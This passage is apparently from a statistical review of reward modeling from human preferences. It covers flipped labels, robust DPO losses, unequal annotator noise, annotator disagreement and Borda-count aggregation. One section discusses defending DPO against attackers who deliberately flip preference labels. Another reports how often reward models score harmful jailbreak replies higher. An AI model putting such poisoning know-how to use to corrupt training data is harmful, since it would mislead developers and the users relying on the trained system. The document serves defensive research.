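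All of this assumes fixed embeddings and a true reward that is linear in them. Developers who train the whole network change the embeddings as they fit the reward, and the theorems of Ruud and of Li and Duan do not cover that case.

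## Flipped labels

A flipped label misrecords an annotator's choice, which is a separate problem from a wrong link that misdescribes how annotators choose. Studying the effect of flips first requires setting aside the many labels that only look like errors.

### Noise the model expects

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will sometimes pick the response with the lower reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how much this matters. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotators' true reward, sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and formed 300,000 pairs. In one version of the dataset, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the other, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probability for its pair, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. A reward gap of 0.68 in every pair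 would produce the same share.

They then trained small reward models on increasingly large subsets of each dataset. To measure a model's usefulness, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and recorded the gain in true reward at the best sample size. Their theory predicts that this gain grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 98.9% for one with 1.7 billion. With noisy labels, it still explained 95.1% and 96.3%, but $\log M$ without the root fitted marginally better for the smaller model. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

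The trend persisted because the likelihood assigns these labels their correct probabilities. In the proof, Aouad and colleagues score each response by the share of its comparisons it wins, and the randomness averages out as comparisons accumulate. These labels even carry information that noiseless ones lack, because a 60–40 split shows how large the gap between two responses is, not just which one is preferred, which is all a 100–0 split shows.

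### What unexpected flips do

Now suppose that each label, once chosen, flips with probability $\rho$, the flip rate. The dataset shows $y$ as the winner if the annotator chose $y$ and no flip occurred, or chose $y'$ and one did:

$$q = (1-\rho)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \rho\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the flips fits the log-odds of $q$ instead of $\Delta$. With $\rho = 0.1$:

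| True preference | True log-odds | Recorded preference | Recorded log-odds | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 80% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 46% |

Flipped labels multiply small gaps by about $1-2\rho$ and shrink large gaps much more. With a flip rate of 10%, a response that every annotator preferred would win only 90% of the time in the dataset, so the recorded log-odds cannot exceed $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, however many labels are collected. The ceiling is 2.94 for a flip rate of 5% and 4.60 for 1%.

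Random flips therefore amount to a wrong link, $F(\Delta) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\sigma(\Delta)$. This link is symmetric, and it is increasing when $\rho$ is below ½, so both guarantees for wrong links still hold. One applies when every pair is compared equally often, and the other applies when the average embedding difference is linear in the true gap.

Without such a condition, flips can reverse the order. Suppose B's true reward is 1.5 above D's, D's is 1.5 above C's, and annotators compare only B with D, D with C, and A with C. At a flip rate of 10%, each gap of 1.5 appears as 1.12, so the fit puts B 2.24 above C. If A's true reward is 4 above C's, the fit puts A only 2.05 above C. A then ranks below B, although its true reward is 1 higher. Raising A's reward further would not correct the order, because the fitted gap between A and C cannot exceed 2.20 at this flip rate.

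### Misclassification in econometrics

Econometricians met this problem in survey data, where respondents misreport whether they changed jobs or received a benefit. In linear regression, errors in the measured outcome are usually harmless. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) explains that if the errors are unrelated to the inputs and to the regression's own noise, the coefficients stay unbiased and only become less precise. Errors in a binary outcome cannot meet this condition. They always depend on the true value, because a 1 can only be misrecorded as a 0 and a 0 only as a 1.

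Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, gave the standard treatment. They let a true 0 appear as 1 with probability $a_0$ and a true 1 appear as 0 with probability $a_1$, which makes the probability of a recorded 1

$$a_0 + (1-a_0-a_1)\,F(b\cdot x).$$

Ordinary logit and probit estimates are then inconsistent. In their simulations, misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes caused considerable bias even in large samples. Maximising the likelihood with $a_0$ and $a_1$ included gives consistent estimates if $F$ is correct and $a_0 + a_1 < 1$, which means that a recorded 1 is more likely when the true outcome is 1 than when it is 0.

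Preference labels are a simpler case if the order of the two responses is random. An interface might make it easier to click the left response by mistake than the right one, but each response appears on the left half the time, so the two error rates act like a single flip rate of $(a_0+a_1)/2$.

Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, examine how estimates change when the analyst ignores errors in the labels. If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, every effect of an input on the recorded probability is multiplied by the same factor, $1-a_0-a_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the error rates for true 0s and true 1s. Meyer and Mittag find that the estimated probit coefficients nevertheless do not necessarily keep their signs and relative sizes. The fitted curve runs from 0 to 1, but the recorded probabilities level off before reaching those limits, and this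 mismatch affects all the coefficients.

For a reward model, this can change the relative weight of two qualities. Suppose some pairs in a dataset differ only in whether the response refuses a harmful request, with a true gap of 4.60. The other pairs differ only in style, with a true gap of 0.41, so a refusal is worth about 11 improvements in style. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the fitted gaps are 2.11 and 0.32, and a refusal is worth about 6.5. Both coefficients keep their signs, but a response that correctly refuses in poor style may now score lower than a polished one that complies.

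If the errors depend on the inputs, even the signs of the estimated coefficients can be wrong. Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in binary choice models*, the published version of the study, add that the bias shrinks coefficients toward zero in most situations, but not all.

### The influence of one wrong label

In the weighing example, a single miscopied reading could move the average arbitrarily far. A preference label can only be wrong by being flipped, which reduces the influence of an error but does not put an upper bound on it.

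Let the reward be linear in the embedding, with coefficients $b$, and let $z$ be the embedding of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The loss for one label is $-\log\sigma(b\cdot z)$, with gradient

$$-\big(1-\sigma(b\cdot z)\big)\,z.$$

Flipping the label replaces $z$ by $-z$, and the gradient becomes $\sigma(b\cdot z)\,z$. The flipped gradient minus the original one is $z$ for every $b$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same identity for DPO, where the difference is $\beta z$ if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features.

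With $n$ labels, the flip therefore moves the estimate by about $-A^{-1}z/n$, where $A$ is the average curvature of the loss. The label contributes a factor of at most one to the gradient, but that factor multiplies $z$, and the loss doesn't limit how large $z$ can be.

If the two responses in each of 1,000 comparisons differ by one unit of a single feature, and the response with more of it wins 900 times, the estimate is $b = 2.20$. Flipping one of those 900 labels lowers it to 2.19. Adding one wrong label to the original data instead lowers it to 2.09 if the new pair differs by 10 units, and to 1.39 if it differs by 100. A correct label on either pair would barely change the estimate.

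Yang and colleagues use this to defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The length of $z$ does not depend on which response is labelled the winner, so a developer can compute it for every pair before training and drop the pairs where a flip would matter most. Some of the dropped pairs are informative, and the paper's error bound has a separate term for the lost information. When every layer of the network is trained, the gradient of the reward gap replaces $z$. This gradient changes during training, so the identity no longer gives a fixed score for each pair.

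### Three losses for a known flip rate

Suppose the developer knows $\rho$. Let $\Delta$ now be the fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner. The direct approach of Hausman and colleagues puts the flip rate inside the likelihood:

$$-\log\big(\rho + (1-2\rho)\,\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats each label as a mixture of itself and its opposite:

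$$-(1-\rho)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \rho\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

$$\frac{-(1-\rho)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \rho\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\rho}.$$

This last loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label for any parameters, so Chowdhury and colleagues call it unbiased.

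The formulas look alike but give very different results when a label contradicts the model. The table shows the pull of one label on the fitted gap when $\rho = 0.1$. A positive pull widens the gap in favour of the recorded winner.

| Loss | $\Delta=-5$ | $\Delta=-2$ | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Flip rate in likelihood | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
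| Label smoothing | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Unbiased loss | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

When the likelihood includes the flip rate, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no pull, because under this likelihood it is probably a flip. The drawback, as with the Student-t likelihood, is that the loss is not convex. Label smoothing subtracts $\rho$ from every ordinary pull. The unbiased loss adds $\rho/(1-2\rho)$, here 0.125, so wrong labels pull harder than they do under the ordinary loss, and the method depends on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh them.

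With unlimited labels on a pair, the first and third losses recover the true gap, but label smoothing does not. Its fitted probability is $\rho + (1-2\rho)q$, as if the labels had gone through a second round of flips. A true log-odds of 2.20 becomes 1.52 in the data and 1.13 after smoothing. Smoothing can still help with real data, where most pairs have a single label. A flexible network would otherwise push every fitted gap on these pairs towards infinity, whereas with smoothing the gap stops at 2.20.

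Putting the flip rate in the likelihood also biases the value of the loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but the minimum is still at the true rewards if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If no rewards reproduce the unflipped probabilities, the unbiased loss has an advantage because its minimizer still converges to the projection that clean labels would give, while the likelihood with the flip rate generally leads to a different projection.

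#### The cost in labels

Even a perfect correction cannot restore the information lost to flips. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, flips multiply the number of labels needed by roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. The Fisher information per label falls by exactly this factor when the responses are evenly matched, and by more when one is strongly preferred. At a reward gap of 4, 10% flips reduce it by a factor of 9, because most labels favoring the lower-reward response are flips.

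#### Experiments with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 comparisons to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped each label with probability 0.4 and used that rate in the corrections. The table shows the average true reward of the generated reviews for DPO and for the two-stage method, which fits a reward model first.

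| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, no correction | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then policy | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse and the two-stage method better, which is consistent with smoothing both shrinking gaps and restraining overfitting. The unbiased loss did best in both cases, but the flips were exactly the kind it assumes.

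A second experiment used Anthropic's public dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown. An assumed rate of 0.1 worked best among those tested, which ranged up to 0.4. With Llama 2 7B, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, smoothing by 39.2%, and the unbiased loss by 51.2%.

### Assuming too high a flip rate

For a pair that wins a share $q$ of its recorded comparisons, the unbiased loss has its minimum where

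$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{q-\rho}{1-2\rho},$$

with $\rho$ now the rate the developer assumes. If $q$ is greater than $1-\rho$, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and no finite gap satisfies the equation.

Suppose the true flip rate is 2% and the developer assumes 10%. A response that annotators prefer 90% of the time wins 88.4% of recorded comparisons. The correction turns this into 98%, so the fitted log-odds are 3.89 instead of 2.20. If annotators prefer a response more than 91.7% of the time (true log-odds above 2.40), it wins more than 90% of recorded comparisons, and its fitted log-odds grow without limit.

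The likelihood that contains the flip rate fails at the same point but less severely. Its gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so in practice training stops at a finite gap. The gradient of the unbiased loss stays constant. At $q = 0.95$ it is 0.0625 per comparison however large the gap is, and the loss falls towards minus infinity. A pair with one label has $q = 1$, so for a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the unbiased loss has no minimum at any positive $\rho$, even the correct one. The theory of Chowdhury and colleagues avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters, and developers also have to limit it, for example by stopping early.

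Underestimating the flip rate does less damage than overestimating it. With no correction, the gap of 2.20 in the earlier table shrinks to 1.52, and any assumed rate between zero and the true rate gives a gap between those two values. A developer who is unsure of the flip rate should therefore prefer a low estimate.

Estimating the flip rate from the same labels is hard. Hug (2010), in *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models*, points out that it is possible only because the shape of $F$ is assumed. Under that assumption, probabilities that level off below 1 imply errors, but a link with heavier tails could explain much of the same pattern without any flips. In Hug's simulations, with 1,000 to 5,000 observations, convergence depended strongly on the starting values. Estimating one common error rate began to improve the coefficient estimates when about 5% of outcomes were wrong,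 though not for every coefficient. Estimating two rates when the true ones were equal gave worse estimates than ignoring the misclassification.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more mistakes, and estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. We shouldn't read this figure as a flip rate, because by a similar count a third of the labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment would be noisy, although none had been flipped.

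Unlike random flips, pair-dependent flips can reverse a preference. If annotators prefer the careful, long response 90% of the time but 60% of the labels on such pairs flip, that response wins 42% of its recorded comparisons. A developer who assumes one flip rate for all pairs cannot correct the reversal.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own flip rate in the likelihood. A logistic regression predicts this rate from the two responses' lengths, their improbability under the language model, and their fitted rewards. When the predicted rate exceeds ½, the label pushes the fit toward the response marked as worse. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

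They tested the method on UltraFeedback with a one-billion-parameter language model. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs at three overall flip rates, and the win rate against the starting model at the highest flip rate.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
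| Unbiased loss, one rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 57.8% |
| Rate depends on pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 69.8% |

At 40%, the unbiased loss was less accurate than both no correction and guessing. Meyer and Mittag found the same pattern when they compared survey answers about food stamps with administrative records. In every case they examined, estimators that assumed errors were unrelated to the inputs made the bias worse when that assumption was false.

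The success of the pair-dependent method is weaker evidence than it appears. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of the same kinds of features, and flipped every pair whose simulated rate exceeded 0.8. They made the correction harder by letting it use only the length features, but human mistakes are unlikely to follow so regular a rule. The theory is also partly circular, because the policy is consistent if the flip model is accurate, and the flip model converges if the policy is accurate. The method may also mistake a genuine disagreement between annotators, or a real preference for the shorter response when the lengths differ greatly, for a recording error and reverse it.

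Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, drop the features and estimate a weight between 0 and 1 for each label. At a weight of 1 the label counts as given, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so only labels that conflict with the model's predictions lose weight. In tests with 10–30% of labels flipped, the policy's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose. The win rate was also higher than that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so part of the gain must come from something other than undoing the added flips.

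Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. If the true gap $\Delta$ is known and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, which is 10% at a gap of 2.20 and 40% at 0.41. Finding every flip among $n$ labels requires gaps of about $\log n$, or 11.5 for 100,000 labels. At that gap, annotators would choose the better response 99.999% of the time.

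So at realistic gaps, correcting individual labels will also change some that were never flipped. If annotators prefer a response 90% of the time and no label is flipped, ten labels in a hundred still contradict the model. Reversing all ten would raise the estimated gap from 2.20 to infinity. The consistency theorem of Luo and colleagues covers only the direction of the coefficients, not their size, so it does not rule out this inflation.

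*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) minimises the loss under the least favourable preference probabilities near the recorded ones, without using a flip rate. The method protects against many kinds of error but cannot recover a gap that flips have shrunk.

Outside information about the errors helps more. Meyer and Mittag found that estimators tended to be more robust when they used more of this information, such as the overall rate of underreporting. Estimators that let errors depend on the inputs worked well when they had validation data or an accurate model of misreporting. A developer could get similar information by including pairs with an undisputed winner, such as a correct answer and an unrelated one, and counting how often the wrong response is labeled the winner. This measures the flip rate without assuming a link function, but only for pairs that are this easy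 to judge.

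## Noise that differs between annotators, prompts and responses

Even a dataset without recording errors can violate the Bradley–Terry model, because some annotators judge more consistently than others and some prefer different responses. The model uses a single logistic link with one noise scale and one reward for all annotators, so it can't represent either difference.

### Unequal noise scales

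In linear regression, noise whose variance differs between observations makes the least-squares estimate less precise than it could be, but does not change the value it converges to. Suppose half the ratings of a response come from careful annotators, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and half from careless ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 4. The plain average of $n$ ratings has variance $8.5/n$. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its variance gives an average that converges to the same value with variance $1.9/n$, so the plain average needs about 4.5 times as many ratings to be equally precise.

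With binary labels, by contrast, estimates that assume a constant noise scale are inconsistent when the scale varies with the inputs. *Specification Error in Probit Models* (Yatchew and Griliches, 1985) is the standard reference for this result. An annotator whose latent noise has scale $\tau$ prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$, where $\lambda = 1/\tau$ is the scale factor. This probability depends only on the product $\lambda\Delta$, so a small gap seen by a careful annotator can produce the same probability as a larger gap seen by a careless one.

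Suppose careful annotators with a scale factor of 2 compare A with C, and careless annotators with a scale factor of 0.5 compare B with C.

| Comparison | True gap | Scale factor | Probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

With C at 0, the fit gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, although B is better. It predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, but careful annotators would choose B 88% of the time and careless ones 62%. Neither more labels nor the sandwich covariance would correct this error.

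A simulation in Stata's *Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood* fitted an ordinary probit to data whose noise scale depended on the inputs, using 2,000 samples of 10,000 observations each. The true average effect of one input on the choice probability was −0.210, but the probit estimated −0.099. Even a test with robust standard errors rejected the true value in every sample. The probit was more accurate for a categorical input in the same model, estimating −0.193 when the true effect was −0.190.

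Random assignment removes much of the problem when only the annotators differ. If half the annotators are careful and half careless, and each pair goes to one at random, every pair has the same link, $\tfrac12\sigma(2\Delta) + \tfrac12\sigma(0.5\Delta)$. In the example, A then beats C 75% of the time and B beats C 86% of the time, and the fit gives A 1.11 and B 1.79, which is the right order. The link still isn't logistic, so the fit needs one of the earlier guarantees for wrong links, but a response no longer scores higher just because a careful annotator judged it.

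Assigning annotators to prompts at random does not remove differences in difficulty between prompts. If annotators struggle to check proofs, their scale factor is low on every pair of proofs. This leaves the order of responses to any one proof prompt unchanged, but a reward model shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose correctness is worth 3 and a warm tone is worth 1. Responses to proof prompts differ only in correctness, and annotators judge them with a scale factor of 0.25. Responses to greetings differ only in tone, and annotators judge them with a scale factor of 1. The fitted values are then 0.75 for correctness and 1 for tone, so on a new prompt the model scores a warm wrong answer higher than a curt right one.

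Noise can also vary between responses, since long or unusual ones may get more erratic valuations than short, plain ones. If responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and Gaussian latent noise with standard deviations of 2.5, 0.71 and 0.71, then A beats C 78% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. A fit to those two comparisons ranks B first, even though A has the higher true reward and would beat B 65% of the time in a direct comparison. Extra noise in a response's valuations pulls all its preference rates towards an even split, which lowers the fitted reward of a good response and raises that of a bad one.

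### Estimating the scale along with the reward

The obvious way to account for differences in noise between annotators is to estimate a scale factor for each one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models this factor as a linear function of the annotator's background. One coefficient of the function has to be fixed, because otherwise doubling all scale factors and halving all rewards would leave the likelihood unchanged. The loss is convex in either the rewards or the scale factors when the other is held fixed, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates between optimizing the two.

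They applied it to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries scored conversations with language models. Turning the scores into choices gave 42,306 comparisons. The scale factor was 0.28 higher than the baseline group's for annotators aged 55–64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for those fluent in English.

Liu and colleagues call the scale factor "rationality", a reading that assumes everyone shares one reward. A group that agrees with the others about most things but dislikes long responses would look less rational in this model. The model also allows negative factors, under which people with the opposite taste would count as preferring worse responses.

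Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, explain why we cannot always determine this from the data. A probit with varying noise has the same likelihood as a probit with constant noise and a different formula for the mean. We therefore cannot distinguish an annotator who judges twice as precisely from one who cares twice as much about everything.

Such models are also hard to fit. Keele and Park simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each and fitted the correct model to each sample. The nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficients only 82–86% of the time. With four ordered answers instead of two, coverage rose to 95–99%. This is a reason to ask annotators how much better a response is, as some preference datasets already do.

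A scale factor for each person may still be too simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and describes recent models that let the factor depend on context.

### Annotators with different rewards

With unequal noise scales, everyone at least agrees which response is better. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 4. Each person follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The pooled labels favour A with probability

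$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) = 0.536,$$

so the fit puts A ahead by 0.14. But the average reward gap is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, which favours B.

The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so making a strong preference even stronger barely changes the choice probability. If the 40% favoured B by 100 instead of 4, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons. Averaging logistic curves does not generally give the logistic curve of the average gap, and with several responses the averaged probabilities may not correspond to any set of rewards. For example, if three equal groups rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even if nobody makes a mistake.

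Milder disagreement between annotators distorts the estimated gap less. If annotators' gaps for a pair are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled log-odds are about 0.62. The spread acts like extra latent noise and shrinks the gap without changing its sign. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) describes the same effect of unobserved heterogeneity on logit coefficients. In linear regression, by contrast, leaving out an influence that is unrelated to the other inputs does not bias their coefficients.

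### Why the pooled fit is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out in *Distributional Preference Learning* what the fit recovers from such mixed data. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and each response has its own score, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

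The result follows from the balance condition for equally weighted pairs, under which a response that wins more often gets a higher fitted reward. The condition does not require the preference probabilities to come from a single person or from any particular link function.

For annotators who always pick the response they value more, Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret a response's Borda count as the average of its percentiles in each annotator's ranking of the pool. An annotator's favorite response therefore gets the same percentile whether they find it slightly or vastly better than the next best.

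The ranking therefore depends on what else is in the pool. Let 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. With only A and B in the pool, A wins. Adding C changes the result:

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 60% | 60% |
| B | 40%, 100% | 70% |
| C | 40%, 0% | 20% |

B now ranks first, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. The majority could put A back in first place by claiming to like B least, which would cut B's count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, which social choice theorists have long recognized in elections.

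Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Divisive responses violate the assumption that the distribution is the same for every response. In one of their simulations, each response has a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is its number. Above 0.8, its utility is twice its number half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average utility is still its number. The responses above 0.8 are therefore the best on average, but their Borda counts run from 0.45 to 0.55, the same as those of responses numbered 0.35 to 0.45. The fitted rewards followed the Borda count closely.

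A better algorithm cannot fix this using anonymous choices alone. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, the data are the same whether the minority's preference is weak or strong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, any method that produces a single ranking will sometimes rank the options in the wrong order of average utility.

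Hidden context can arise without disagreement between people. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both gets no input indicating which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The harmful reply scored higher 3.7% of the time with a model trained on the harmlessness labels, 52.4% with one trained on the helpfulness labels, and 25.1% with one trained on both. They then fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the lowest 1% of that distribution cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

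### How much average utility the pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses with probability $\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$, with the same $\lambda$ for everyone. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

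$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\lambda = 5$.

This bound comes from a population in which about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. At $\lambda = 5$, the few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel, so every comparison is a coin toss. The special response is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but nothing in the labels identifies it.

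RLHF does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 at $\lambda = 5$, and grows at least in proportion to $\lambda$. When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\lambda$. In their example, annotators mostly compare two responses with a third that the reference policy almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the comparison that matters, which is between the first two responses. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

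An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum in every case studied. It looks, without using a reward, for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted policy. These are worst-case results for populations built to be difficult, so a developer cannot infer from them how much an actual reward model loses.

Questions richer than pairwise comparisons can recover some of the missing information. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A–B–C and half ranks them C–B–A. The population splits evenly on every pair, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when asked to pick the best of the three, nobody in the divided population chooses B, while indifferent people choose it a third of the time. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis similarly argue that binary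 comparisons can be insufficient for DPO when annotators belong to unobserved groups, and that developers need choices among three responses or other richer feedback. Their method then infers the groups and trains a policy for each.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

The best measurements come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 39% of pairs had diverging preferences. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs, and 24% diverged. The count of diverging pairs excludes those on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

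Such rates are compatible with a single shared reward. If four independent annotators each chose the better response 88% of the time, which corresponds to an ordinary reward gap of 2, they would fail to be unanimous on about 40% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore examined the divided pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
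|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table makes this plausible, but the samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. When three of them labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately (kappa of about 0.6). A difference in length also doesn't prove that the same annotator would choose the shorter response again.

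Annotators may also split because they were forced to choose when they would rather have declared a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split reflects such forced choices or lasting differences between people. Binary labels look the same in both cases. This is less of a concern for MultiPref, which allowed ties, but many datasets do not allow them.

Whatever the cause of disagreement between annotators, it had little effect on the scores from the reward models Zhang and colleagues trained. One model predicted HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly favoured one response and some the other. Training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote instead of the majority label made its predictions less extreme. On MultiPref pairs with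 high agreement, its average probability for the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. But its predictions still didn't distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

### Many labels from one person

Differences between annotators also make each annotator's labels dependent on one another. Someone who likes short responses will favour them in pair after pair. Borjas and Sueyoshi (1994) study a probit model in which all members of a group share an error term. For preference labels, the group is the set of labels from one annotator. A term that raises the valuations of both responses equally would cancel in the comparison, so the shared term has to be a taste for something that differs between the responses, such as length.

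As long as the number of annotators keeps growing, variation in taste changes the pooled probabilities, and through them the limit, exactly as it would if every label came from a new person. Repeated labels from the same annotator do affect the standard errors. If each annotator supplies $m$ labels and the scores of any two of them have correlation $c$, the variance of the estimate is $1 + (m-1)c$ times what independence would imply. The version of PRISM that Liu and colleagues used has about 28 comparisons per annotator, so a correlation of 0.1 would make the true standard errors 1.9 times as large as the computed ones. Their theory assumes independent comparisons, so their narrow intervals for the effects of age and background may understate the uncertainty.

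If a developer keeps buying labels from the same 20 annotators, the fit converges to the tastes of those 20 people. When half the population prefers longer responses, the share among 20 randomly chosen people typically differs from the true share by 11 percentage points, and even a million labels from them would not reduce that error.

Yet repeated labels are valuable when the developer knows who gave them. The developer cannot distinguish lasting tastes from random choices with one vote per person, but can begin to with 28. Personalised reward models use this information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one version in which the weight on each feature of a response depends on information about the annotator, so the model can learn that some people value brevity and others detail. To limit the number of parameters, it assumes that a few underlying dimensions account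 for most differences in taste.

### Whether the average is the intended target

A developer might reply that none of this is a failure. One chatbot has to serve everybody, so it needs some summary of their preferences, and a pooled fit supplies one. On this view, the reward is meant to summarize the population's preferences rather than represent any one person's valuation. The estimate converges to that summary, so whether the model is misspecified is irrelevant.

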